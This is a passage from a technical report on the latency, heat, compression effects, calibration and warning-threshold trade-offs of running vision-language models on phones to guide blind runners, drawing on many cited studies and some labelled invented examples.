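With the small picture, either model could produce "stop" within the 0.6 seconds it has, but the picture shows little detail. If the camera has a 70-degree view, a bicycle standing across the path ten metres away is about 27 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, and a bollard is two or three. With the large picture, the runner would cover five metres before Qwen3.5-2B produced its first word and 14 metres before NEO1.5-2B did.

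A model that is still processing one picture can't start on the next, so the delay can be longer than a single timing shows. If the bicycle comes into view just after the model has started, the runner waits for that answer and then for another. Murthy and colleagues measured the time to first output for a much smaller model, FastVLM-0.5B, on a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip. It was 0.36 seconds when the picture was encoded as 24 tokens, 0.50 seconds at 64 tokens and 0.85 seconds at 224.

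At the fastest setting, the delay would average 0.64 seconds, made up of half a cycle of waiting, a full cycle of work and 0.10 seconds of audio. That is within the 0.78 seconds available. In the worst case, the wait is a full cycle and the total is 0.82 seconds, which is too late. Whether the warning reached the runner in time would therefore depend only on when the bicycle appeared. Starting on each new picture before finishing the last would shorten the wait, but the two runs would compete for the same memory.

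### What heat does to the timing

Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, and most phones have no fan. Past a certain temperature, the phone's software protects the hardware and the owner's hand by lowering the chip's clock speed, which is called thermal throttling.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had several devices write the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause after each. All ran a text-only model with 1.5 billion weights. The two phones used their GPUs, and a Raspberry Pi computer used a separate NPU, the Hailo-10H.

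| | Wait for first token | Fastest writing (tokens/s) | Slowest writing (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 0.27–0.54 s | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 90–104 s | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Hailo-10H | 1.286–1.290 s | 6.92 | 6.91 |

The iPhone lost about 40% of its writing speed within three runs, according to the paper's summary, though the figure for the early drop in its discussion is 27%. The third run began less than a minute into the test. The Galaxy settled about 15% below its peak, but only because the researchers had kept it cool by turning the screen off and feeding in the request in small pieces. Feeding it in this way caused most of the long wait for the first token. The phone had throttled more with less careful settings.

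For a one-word warning, the wait for the first token matters more than how fast the model generates the rest. On the iPhone, this wait doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 seconds when the phone got hot. A runner covers 0.9 metres in 0.27 seconds and 1.8 metres in 0.54, so an app tuned on a cool iPhone would give its warnings nearly a metre late on a hot one.

The Hailo's time barely varied, so a designer could promise 1.29 seconds with some confidence. But that is still too slow for the bicycle, and the iPhone at its worst was more than twice as fast. Whether a device can meet a deadline depends on the slowest time it will reliably stay under, not on its average or how little it varies, and nobody knows that limit for the iPhone yet. The 0.54 seconds came from one phone, in a room at 22°C, over about eleven minutes. On a summer run, the phone might be in direct sun against a warm body, though moving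 air would help cool it.

Running a model on a phone's NPU can keep the chip much cooler than running it on the CPU. Murthy and colleagues ran FastVLM-0.5B continuously for 15 minutes on each. The chip reached 82°C and throttled when using the CPU, but levelled off at 66°C without throttling when using the NPU. They also ran the model 100 times in a row on the NPU without any slowdown. But *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* tested a larger model on the same Snapdragon chip, and the NPU reached 95°C while encoding the first screenshots. It later peaked at 107°C, and it slowed down as it heated up.

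The size of the job probably explains most of the difference. Murthy and colleagues used pictures 336 pixels square, and a full screenshot has 23 times as many pixels. The video task is closer to guidance because it was a stream of small pictures. During that task, the NPU mostly stayed between 50 and 65°C, but the outside of the phone still reached about 55°C within two minutes, well above the researchers' 43°C reference for touch. So a phone could become too hot to wear before its chip was hot enough to throttle.

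Power use also limits how long the guidance can last. Project Guideline's engineers wanted a battery to last three hours. A typical 5,000 mAh battery holds about 19 watt-hours, so the whole phone could average a little over six watts. *Efficient Deployment of Vision-Language Models on Mobile Devices* (2025) measured 10 to 12 watts for a model running on the CPU of a OnePlus 13R, enough to empty such a battery in under two hours. Running models on the GPU drew 1.3 to 3.5 watts, but one GPU run took 18 seconds to encode a picture.

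The NPU looks like the best choice for guidance, where the model reads a lot and writes very little. In Cai and colleagues' tests on the OnePlus 15, Qualcomm's program on the NPU used about a third as much energy as the CPU to read a token, but more than three times as much as the CPU to write one.

### Slowing down before the phone has to

Ordinary throttling starts when the phone is already too hot. Two research systems try to predict the heat and act earlier.

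*EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) slows the phone's NPU and memory while the model writes, because people take in text more slowly than a phone can produce it. Listeners manage about 3.3 tokens a second, and the software slows the chips only as long as the model still produces five or ten. It also predicts how hot the back of the phone will be in 21 seconds, using the last 20 seconds of temperatures and the power the NPU is likely to draw. It normally makes a new prediction every 21 seconds, but does so every second once a prediction comes close to the 42°C limit. If a prediction reaches the limit, the software chooses slower settings.

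In a test that started at 37°C, a phone running at full speed reached 42°C in 40 seconds. It took 165 seconds at lower speeds without prediction, and about 218 seconds with prediction. When the researchers dropped the minimum speed, the phone stayed below the limit for over 350 seconds.

That is a large improvement for a chat assistant, but a runner would gain less. EnerInfer saves energy only while the model generates text. While the model processes its input, EnerInfer runs the chips at full speed so that the first word comes quickly. A guidance app processes a new picture several times a second and usually produces no speech in response.”350 seconds” is also less than a quarter of a 25-minute run.

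*ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes software that, before choosing a clock speed, estimates how much heat the coming work will produce, how that heat will spread through the chip, and how far below its temperature limit the chip will then be. The researchers tested it on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles, in a chamber at 65°C. With ThermE, the device missed its response-time targets for 5.7% of requests, compared with 12.3% for the best competing method and 31.4% with the default settings.

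With ThermE, the chip throttled sooner, after 30 seconds instead of 63, because ThermE lets it run hot when that gets more answers out on time. It missed fewer targets as a result. A guidance app should also put timing ahead of temperature, since the runner needs prompt warnings however hot the chip is. But the target in that test was six seconds to the first token, and about one request in 18 still missed its targets. Both the delay and the miss rate are too high for a stop warning.

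### Competition from other apps

A guidance app shares the phone with everything else running on it. A call may come in, the photo app may start sorting pictures, or another app may be drawing a map. Android and iOS let an app request priority but don't guarantee that its work will finish by a certain time.

A phone's operating system can hardly guarantee that a program will finish on time. In a car's braking system, engineers know every program that will run and the longest time each can take, so they can reserve time for the urgent ones. A phone has to run whatever its owner installs, and nobody has worked out the worst case for that mixture. It also has to save battery and slow the chip when it overheats, which would break any guarantee about speed. Android and iOS do give special priority to playing audio, so a beep usually sounds promptly once the app requests it, but they don't give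 that priority to the neural network that triggers the beep.

Research schedulers also don't guarantee that tasks will finish on time. *Optimizing Multi-DNN Inference on Mobile Devices through Heterogeneous Processor Co-Execution* (2025) describes a scheduler that divides a phone's processors among several models. It ranks each task by how close it is to its target time, how long it has waited and what resources are available. The targets are service levels rather than hard deadlines.

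On average, everyday apps slow a phone's language model only a little. Zou and colleagues ran a language model in the background on a phone while someone used another app. A web browser cut the model's writing speed by 11%, a shopping app by 8%, and video by 1%.

The rare slow cases can be much worse than the average. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) measured this on a small medical computer, not a phone, by running a model on the CPU while other programs kept the CPU busy:

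| Other load on the CPU | Average time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| 50% | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |

Even a light load made the slowest cases six times slower. At 15 frames a second, a delay beyond the 99th percentile would occur roughly every seven seconds. When the same model ran on the GPU, its average latency stayed below 11 milliseconds while the CPU, memory, disk and Bluetooth were all busy.

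Giving a model its own accelerator therefore protects it well, as long as nothing else uses that accelerator. An app that runs an obstacle detector and a language model together creates this conflict by itself. *TZ-LLM* (2025) reports that both ran more slowly when they shared an NPU than when each ran alone. The NPU also depends on the CPU for work, so a busy CPU can leave it waiting. Cai and colleagues counted about 533 operations for each token llama.cpp generated, and each exchange between the CPU and NPU took 20 to 30 microseconds.

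Memory can also cause delays, mainly when a model has to load. *FlexServe* (2026) compares its design with two simpler ones for running language models in a protected part of a phone's memory. In the simpler designs, the wait for the first token grew rapidly as other software filled the memory, because the system had to gather scattered free space into contiguous blocks.

If the phone closes the guidance app to free memory, restarting it could take far longer than any delay described so far. With nothing left in memory or cache, FastVLM-0.5B took 26.8 seconds to give a complete answer on the NPU, compared with about two seconds when it was already loaded. A runner covers 88 metres in that time. On the CPU, a cold start took 4.2 seconds because the phone didn't have to prepare the model for the NPU again.

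### What the remedies give up

The most direct remedy is to reserve capacity. The app can load its model before the run and keep it loaded, leave the NPU to the hazard detector, and operate at a speed the phone can sustain for an hour instead of its peak. The runner can close other apps. Flight mode would remove more interruptions, but a runner who fell couldn't call for help. Moving the language model to the GPU ends the queue for the NPU, but the two processors still share memory and heat. On the Jetson, Lu and colleagues found that every degree of warming in the GPU warmed the CPU by 0.86 degrees. A separate accelerator would avoid much of this. The Raspberry Pi and Hailo together drew under two watts, but the runner would have to carry, charge and connect them.

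Processing fewer frames reduces power use and heat. Going from 15 frames a second to five cuts the model's work by two thirds, but it can add as much as 0.13 seconds of waiting, in which the runner covers 44 cm. The lower rate adds a longer delay to filtering. If the app waits for two more frames to confirm a hazard before it sounds a warning, that takes 0.13 seconds at 15 frames a second and 0.4 seconds at five.

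Lowering the resolution speeds up only some models. Qwen3.5-2B turns a smaller picture into fewer tokens, so it answers sooner. Gemma4-E2B makes 256 tokens from a picture of any size, so shrinking the picture loses detail and saves almost no time. InternVL3.5-1B cuts pictures into tiles, and its token count jumps from 256 at 448 pixels to 1,280 at 672, then stays the same at 784. For that model, 784 pixels is a better choice than 672, with accuracy of 32.5% rather than 30.7% on one test of real-world scenes. For every model, the smallest hazard that the runner needs to know about, such as the bollard that is only two or three pixels wide, limits how far the resolution can be lowered.

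A smaller model saves the most. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on the CPU of a Galaxy S25 Ultra. They judged models of up to about three billion weights fast enough for conversation, while the largest took well over ten seconds to write an answer of up to 100 tokens. In their early trials, the models did not run reliably on cheaper phones, which many blind runners will own.

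A small model that does one job can slow down much more before it falls behind. Project Guideline's segmentation model took 12 milliseconds a frame on a Pixel 5, and running at 15 frames a second allows 67 milliseconds for each frame. Heat and other apps could make the model take five times as long and it would still keep up. None of the vision-language models comes near that margin. The segmentation model has it because it recognises only the line, and each kind of hazard a developer adds to a small model is one more thing it can get wrong.

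## Checking what a smaller model gets wrong and how sure it is

A model with seven billion weights takes up more than 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Ehsani and colleagues point out that most flagship phones can't give an app that much memory. Developers can make a model fit in several ways, each of which can change what it gets wrong.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.4. The resulting loss of accuracy varies a lot between models. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* that going from 16 bits to four lowered one small text model's accuracy by 1.25 points and another's by 20 points.

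Pruning sets some of the weights, usually the smallest, to zero. Distillation trains a small model to copy the outputs of a large one. A developer can also lower the image resolution, as Project Guideline's engineers did.

### What AI Guide Dog gave up for speed

Jadhav and colleagues shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels, removed the colour and stored the model's weights at 16 bits. At that resolution, the bollard ten metres away would be only one or two pixels wide. This matters less for their app than it would for one made for runners, because they expected walkers to keep using their canes to detect obstacles.

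They also had to choose a model. The simplest processed one frame at a time. PredRNN, a much heavier model, also used the previous five seconds of video. The model they put on the phone processed each frame with a standard image network, then combined the results with a small second network, and also used GPS and walking directions.

| | Left turns caught | Left-turn predictions that were right | Right turns caught | Right-turn predictions that were right |
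|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame model | 54% | 61% | 57% | 70% |
| PredRNN | 55% | 71% | 57% | 75% |
| Model on the phone | 56% | 73% | 58% | 77% |

The researchers rejected PredRNN because its gains didn't justify the extra computing. It predicted fewer false turns but caught hardly any more real ones, so a phone fast enough to run it would still have missed nearly half the turns. The model they chose did slightly better than PredRNN, but it also had directions as input, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy they gave up for speed. The paper also doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the quantised version.

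### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a developer tests a full-size model and a compressed copy on 1,000 pictures of paths:

| | Pictures | Full-size model right | Compressed model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 900 | 860 | 876 |
| Parked bicycle | 80 | 72 | 71 |
| Bollard | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both models are right 95% of the time, but the compressed one misses 17 of the 20 bollards, while the full-size one misses two. The compressed model gives fewer false alarms on clear paths, 24 against 40.

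Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found a milder version of this pattern in image classifiers. They trained the same network 30 times at each level of pruning, to separate the effect of pruning from chance, and tested it on 1,000 classes of object. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly more or less than the average did. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. The classes that did worse lost more, on average, than the others gained.

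Eight-bit quantisation did less harm, with accuracy at 76.5% and 119 classes that appeared to be affected. About 50 would appear affected in such a test by chance alone, so the real number is probably smaller.

The pictures on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed were hard even for the unpruned model, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% overall. When 85 people described a sample, they found several objects in 59% of these pictures and in 40% of the others. They judged that 44% of these pictures required distinguishing very similar things, compared with 9% of the others. A picture of a bollard among signposts on a busy pavement would fit both descriptions. Part of the disagreement was harmless because a fifth of the pictures had wrong or inadequate labels.

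In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) explained why a language model's average accuracy can stay about the same after compression even though its answers change. They counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the quantisation methods they tested produced many flips, up to 13.6% of answers, while accuracy stayed within two points of the original model's.

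Quantisation slightly shifts the probability of every option, so an answer is most likely to change when the top two options are close. They are usually closer when the model is wrong. On one exam-style test, a 70-billion-weight model's first choice led its second by 0.76 on average when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Four-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of those wrong answers became right, which roughly made up for the right answers lost. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises work by Proskurina and colleagues, who likewise found that 4-bit quantisation did most damage where the full model already had low confidence.

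A flip isn't necessarily harmful. If as many answers improve as get worse, the runner is no worse off on average. Flips cause harm when the smaller model makes fewer mistakes about clear paths but more about bollards. They also mean that test results for the full-size model no longer apply to the copy on the phone.

Checking the copy properly takes a lot of pictures. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed text models and their originals. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. Singh also worked out how many questions a developer needs to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin:

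*n* ≈ 6.18 × (share of questions on which only one model is right) / margin²

In the typical comparison that share was 12%, so a margin of two percentage points requires about 1,855 questions. If an obstacle detector behaved similarly, a developer would need that many pictures of bollards to get the same assurance for bollards. Even a margin of five points would require about 300 pictures, and the test above had 20.

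### Vision-language models with fewer bits

Vision-language models show the same pattern. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested three models, each with about eight billion weights, at 16, eight and four bits. One of them, Idefics3, scored 0.4 points higher on a general test at four bits than at 16. But on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, which is closer to what a runner needs to know, 257 of its right answers became wrong and 145 wrong ones became right.

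Quantisation can also improve accuracy. On a different test of whether objects were present, the 8-bit version of another model, Qwen3-VL, corrected 52 of the original's wrong answers and got four wrong that the original had got right. A developer therefore can't predict the effect from the number of bits or from another model's results.

Compression can change a model's scores even when its answers stay the same. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantisation changed only 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers from the model LLaVA. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" moved, on average, about 8% of the way towards the gap the model produced when the researchers replaced the picture with averaged data. At eight bits, it moved 1% of the way. The effect disappeared when they used a plain grey image as the replacement, so it doesn't prove that the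 compressed model relied less on the picture. Still, an app that uses those scores as a measure of confidence could behave differently after compression.

### The same model on another phone

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. Each phone photographed the same pictures of bottles and bags, and the researchers ran one image classifier on all the photos. Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right about at least one phone's photo and wrong about another's.

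Most of the difference came from what the phones did to the pictures. Every phone corrects colours and reduces noise before an app receives a photo. Switching between two programs that do this produced disagreements on 14% of the pictures, and changing the file compression produced them on 5 to 10%. When five phones processed identical files, only 0.64% of the results disagreed. Differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files caused those disagreements, and there were none with another file format. A guidance app can avoid file compression by taking frames straight from the camera, but it can't avoid the phone's image processing.

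A model trained on one phone's pictures can do much worse on another's. *HeteroSwitch* (2024) reports accuracy drops of 1.0% to 50.7%, depending on the pair of phones. All the training and test footage for AI Guide Dog came from the iPhone 13. Jadhav and colleagues added noise and colour changes to the training pictures to imitate other cameras. Cidon and colleagues found that similar random distortions, combined with training the model to give the same answer to both versions of a picture, cut disagreements between an iPhone and a Samsung from about 7% to 4.5%. Nobody has published a test of AI Guide Dog on a second phone.

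Cidon and colleagues' conclusion that processors hardly mattered no longer holds for quantised models on accelerators. In *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), the same 8-bit vision model gave different answers on different devices, though its accuracy didn't change, while the 32-bit version gave identical results on all of them. The cause seems to be rounding. According to *MLVC* (2026), Qualcomm's NPU appears to round additions and multiplications by non-standard rules. Ordinary processor cores are more consistent. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), two 8-bit vision models each gave the same output on two different ARM cores for all 500 test images. Moving a model from the CPU to the NPU, which a developer might do to save power, can therefore change its answers.

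The effect of changing devices varies in size. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that changing only the device altered none of 128 labels for either of two families of text classifier. But when Michelson and colleagues ran the same 4-bit text model file on a Mac and on a small Qualcomm computer, 224 of 1,999 answers differed. Accuracy was 69.3% on one and 68.3% on the other. Each machine repeated its earlier answers when they retested 20 of the questions that had changed, so the differences weren't random. For another model, the largest difference in the probabilities behind the answers was 0.17.

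Some failures are far worse than a rounding difference. An 8-bit number can't be interpreted without its scale, which is the size of one step. *Is INT8 Portable?* reports that Qualcomm's software ignored the scales that came with one model and gave no error message, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%.

### How confidence should match accuracy

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence drops when it is wrong, because the app can then hold back. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, a developer groups a model's answers by confidence and counts how many in each group are right. Here is an invented example for a model that chooses between "hazard" and "clear":

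| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 56% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 69% |
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 85% |

The model is overconfident. When its confidence is 95%, it is right 85% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 9.2 percentage points.

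The last column uses temperature scaling, a common correction. A model computes a raw score for each option, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before that conversion. If "hazard" scores 3 and "clear" scores 0, the model's confidence in "hazard" is 95%. A temperature of 1.73 lowers the score of 3 to 1.73 and the confidence to 85%. The developer picks the temperature that best fits a set of labelled pictures. Here the scaling cuts the average gap to about half a point. It never changes which option scores highest, so it can't correct a wrong answer.

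Adjusting the temperature works well on quantised models too. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) studied models that match a picture to the closest of several captions. In nearly 40% of their 8-bit tests, quantisation alone improved calibration. After they retrained the quantised models and adjusted the temperature, the average calibration error was 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. The result depended on which pictures they used to set the temperature.

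Perfectly calibrated confidence may still not show which answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Poor light, blur and new places

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Ferdous had three versions of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL identify the food in 100 photos, then repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the photos, each at three strengths.

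| | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the darkest photos | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, 16-bit | 90% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 2 billion weights, 4-bit | 89% | 59% | 0.80 |
| 7 billion weights, 4-bit | 94% | 80% | 0.98 |

Quantising the small model hardly affected its accuracy but made its confidence much less informative. Motion blur only slightly reduced the accuracy of any version, while severe glare and low light reduced it a lot.

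Ferdous also set each 4-bit model's confidence cut-off so that the model would answer 90% of the undamaged photos, then kept the same cut-off for the damaged ones. In the strongest glare, the small model answered 12% of all the photos wrongly with confidence above the cut-off, up from 2%. The larger model gave no wrong answers above the cut-off, because its confidence fell and it answered only 44% of the photos. That is a good result, but 44 answers are too few to rule out an error rate as high as about 7%. A model of that size would also probably be too slow on a phone to warn a runner.

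A larger model's confidence isn't always informative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a later 4-bit Qwen model with seven billion weights on open-ended questions about pictures. The model's confidence stayed at about 99.9%, although only 56% of its answers were right. Ferdous had offered four answer options, which may explain part of the difference.

Erol's small model, SmolVLM2-500M, had a slightly higher average calibration error than the larger one, 0.33 against 0.27. In one set of photos, it also answered "yes" every time Erol asked whether a plainly visible object was absent, while the larger model did so 14% of the time. An app that asked such a model "Is the path free of bicycles?" could get a "yes" with a bicycle in the picture. The two models differ in design and precision as well as size, so Erol's comparison can't show which of these caused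 the problem.

Neither study tested rain, which can put drops on the lens and reflections on the ground. Some results suggest that compression makes unusual conditions harder for models to handle. Hooker and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on images with added effects such as fog, blur and noise. Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantisation made models more robust to random noise but less robust to kinds of pictures that weren't in their training data.

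The evidence on unfamiliar places is also limited. Jadhav and colleagues tested AI Guide Dog mostly in places that weren't in its training data, including a grocery store and a Seattle street, so the results give some evidence of how it performs in new locations. But they filmed in well-lit buildings and outdoors by day, so the results don't cover a new street at night.

### Why the guarantees weaken

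A temperature that works for daytime pictures can be wrong at dusk. In the invented example, the correction lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 85% because the model was right 85% of the time on the calibration pictures. If it is right only 60% of the time at dusk, 85% is far too high. Ovadia and colleagues, whom Ferdous cites, showed that confidence estimates generally get worse as the data becomes less like what the model has seen.

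Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer takes 99 labelled pictures that the model hasn't trained on and records the model's confidence in the correct label for each. Suppose the 90th-highest figure is 30%. For each new picture, the app keeps every label with at least 30% confidence. If the model gives "clear path" 60%, "bollard" 35% and "bicycle" 5%, the set contains "clear path" and "bollard".

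If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its figure is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated.

However, the 90% is an average over all pictures. If 2% of them show bollards, the sets could miss every bollard and still include the right answer 90% of the time. The developer can fix this by calibrating each hazard separately, but needs enough pictures of each one to do so.

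The guarantee also depends on new pictures coming from the same source as the old ones. Dusk, rain or a different phone can break that condition. Successive frames from a single run can also break it, because they show nearly the same scene. If the model misses a bollard in one frame, the bollard will probably be missing from the next ten sets too.

Developers can add dark and wet pictures to the calibration set. This lowers the cut-off for including a label, so the prediction sets grow until many frames get both "clear" and "blocked", and the app can't tell which is right.

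## Weighing a wrong instruction against silence

When a phone can't tell whether the path ahead is clear, it can give an instruction that may be wrong, or stay silent about a hazard that may be real. A wrong instruction can cause an accident that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which is a good reason to stay silent. But a runner who depends on the phone will take silence to mean that the way is clear, so a missed hazard can do more harm than a wrong instruction.

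### The case for silence

The case rests on four premises:

1. At speed, the runner can't check an instruction before acting on it.
2. Speech takes time, and the phone can't withdraw it once the runner has heard it.
3. Speech draws attention away from the runner's own hearing.
4. An instruction that confuses left and right can steer the runner into the hazard.

Blind people have ways to check a spoken answer. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) lists trying the system on something familiar, using another sense, asking a sighted person and using a second device. All of these take time. A runner ten metres from a parked bicycle would reach it in three seconds, and needs nearly half of that to hear "move left" and begin to turn.

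People also miss many errors even when they are trying to catch them. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), blind people judged the answers of an object recogniser that was right 76% of the time. They noticed 49% of its errors on average, and felt certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

However, blind people seem to be warier of guidance than of other answers. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) were cautious about relying on an AI assistant for navigation and distances, especially under time pressure. One preferred human help when cones blocked her path, and another said she wouldn't use the assistant in the street. Such caution protects people who can slow down or do without the phone, but it helps someone already running less, because ignoring a correct instruction to "move left" is also dangerous.

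The second premise matters most when the phone corrects itself. If it mistakenly says "move left" and then says "move right" one second later, the runner goes the wrong way for about a second. A runner who veers at 20 degrees moves 1.1 metres sideways in that time, which is most of the way from the middle of a ten-foot path to its edge.

A quick correction can still be useful. *Touvigation* (2026) tested a system that guides blind people to objects indoors, and one participant gained confidence when it immediately detected and corrected a wrong turn. But a wrong turn at walking pace in a room wastes only a few steps. For a runner, "stop" is usually a safer correction than a new direction.

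The third premise concerns what the runner hears besides the phone. In interviews for *Sighted by Default* (2025), 14 of 15 blind and low-vision people said they needed audio that didn't block their hearing. Even with such audio, frequent alerts can interfere with hearing. Some blind people detect obstacles by clicking and listening for echoes. In *The Flexible Action System*, people walking without sight collided with an obstacle less often when they combined this technique with a cane.

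Hearing has limits, though. Bollards and parked bicycles make no noise, and a runner may not be able to pick out a faint echo over footsteps and breathing. The premise is therefore a better argument for short, infrequent instructions than for complete silence.

Confusing left and right does the most harm when the runner would have passed the hazard safely. If a bollard stands half a metre to the left of the runner's course, the runner will pass it if the phone stays silent, but run into it if the phone says "move left". *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with road videos in which a visual cue marked the correct location of a hazard only half the time. Correct cues helped people locate hazards faster, but wrong ones drastically reduced their accuracy.

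However, if the runner is already heading straight for the bollard, a reversed instruction may do no extra harm, because a bollard is narrow and moving either way could avoid it.

### When silence is the worse error

In these premises, silence has no effect, which is true only for a runner who would run the same way without the phone. Many blind runners wouldn't run alone without it. They keep their speed because they hear no warning, but they can't tell whether the phone is silent because the path is clear, because the model has missed a bicycle, or because it has detected something but isn't sure enough to give a warning.

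Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the absence of one "reliance." Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it goes off are complying with it, and people who stay inside because it is quiet are relying on it. A blind runner without a cane or a guide relies on the phone at every step.

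Relying on a system can lead people to take more risks. Song and Wolfe cite a road study in which drivers with forward-collision warnings responded faster when they got too close to the car in front, but also tended to follow more closely. Even so, police records show lower crash rates among cars with these warnings.

A trial with blind and visually impaired people provides direct evidence that missing warnings lead to collisions. Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021) describes the trial, in which 31 adults wore a chest camera and two wristbands for about a month alongside their usual cane or guide dog. One wristband vibrated when something on its side was on a collision course, and both vibrated for something straight ahead. At random times the device switched to a silent mode, which kept recording but gave no warnings.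 Researchers counted collisions in the recordings and found 37% fewer when the warnings were on.

The wearers didn't know when the device was in silent mode. Some may have taken the lack of vibration to mean that the way was clear and walked less carefully than they would have with a cane alone. If so, the 37% overstates how much the device improves on a cane alone, because part of it reflects harm from misplaced reliance on the device. The figure is still a fair measure of what happens when a device people are wearing fails to warn them.

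### How sure the phone must be

A designer can weigh the two errors with a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is right when the runner acts on it. Let *B* be the benefit of a right instruction and *H* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with staying silent. On average, giving the instruction gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*. Silence counts as zero because it is the baseline. The phone should therefore speak when

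*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a wrong instruction does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then *B* = 1, *H* = 3 and the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. At that level, three of every four instructions are right on average. The three right ones gain 3 in total, the wrong one loses 3, and the runner ends up no better off than with silence.

Delay raises the threshold because a late instruction does less good. If it does only half as much good, *B* falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 3/3.5, or about 0.86. Waiting for more frames can increase the phone's confidence in the instruction, but it is worth doing only if that confidence rises faster than the threshold.

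These thresholds are hard to meet. AI Guide Dog was correct 73% of the time when it predicted a left turn and 77% of the time when it predicted a right turn. If a phone used those averages as its confidence in each prediction, it would announce only right turns at a threshold of 0.75 and neither kind of turn at 0.86.

The rule also works only if *p* is the real chance of being right, so an overconfident model would sometimes speak when it should stay silent.

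A runner's reliance on silence is counted in *B*, because the benefit of a right instruction is the harm that silence would have allowed. *B* is small for a walker whose cane would find the bicycle anyway, but it might be six times as large for a runner with no other protection. With *B* = 6 and *H* = 3, the threshold falls to 0.33, so the phone should give an instruction even when it is more likely to be wrong than right, provided its chance of being right is above 0.33.

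So the argument for silence depends on who is using the phone, what else protects them, and numbers that nobody has measured. A developer can estimate *p* from test pictures, but estimating *B* and *H* requires judging how bad a grazed knee is compared with a broken wrist, and how often each would happen.

### Why "stop" usually needs less certainty than "move left"

On an empty path, a false "stop" costs the runner a few seconds and some patience. A false "move left" can take the runner off the path. The table shows how the threshold changes, using invented values on the same scale:

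| Instruction and situation | *B* | *H* | Speak above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move left", on time | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| "Move left", late | 0.5 | 3 | 86% |
| "Move left", runner with no other protection | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| "Stop", empty path | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| "Stop", cyclist close behind | 1 | 3 | 75% |

"Stop" is also more likely to be right, because it requires only a hazard ahead, while "move left" also requires clear space on the left. Suppose the phone estimates an 80% chance of a hazard and, if there is one, an 85% chance that the left side is clear. Then "move left" has a 68% chance of being right (0.80 × 0.85), which is below its 75% threshold. "Stop" has an 80% chance, far above its 20% threshold on an empty path.

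A "stop" instruction also still helps somewhat if it comes late, because a runner who has started slowing down hits the bicycle at a lower speed. But if "move left" comes late, it may send the runner towards a pedestrian who has since stepped into that space.

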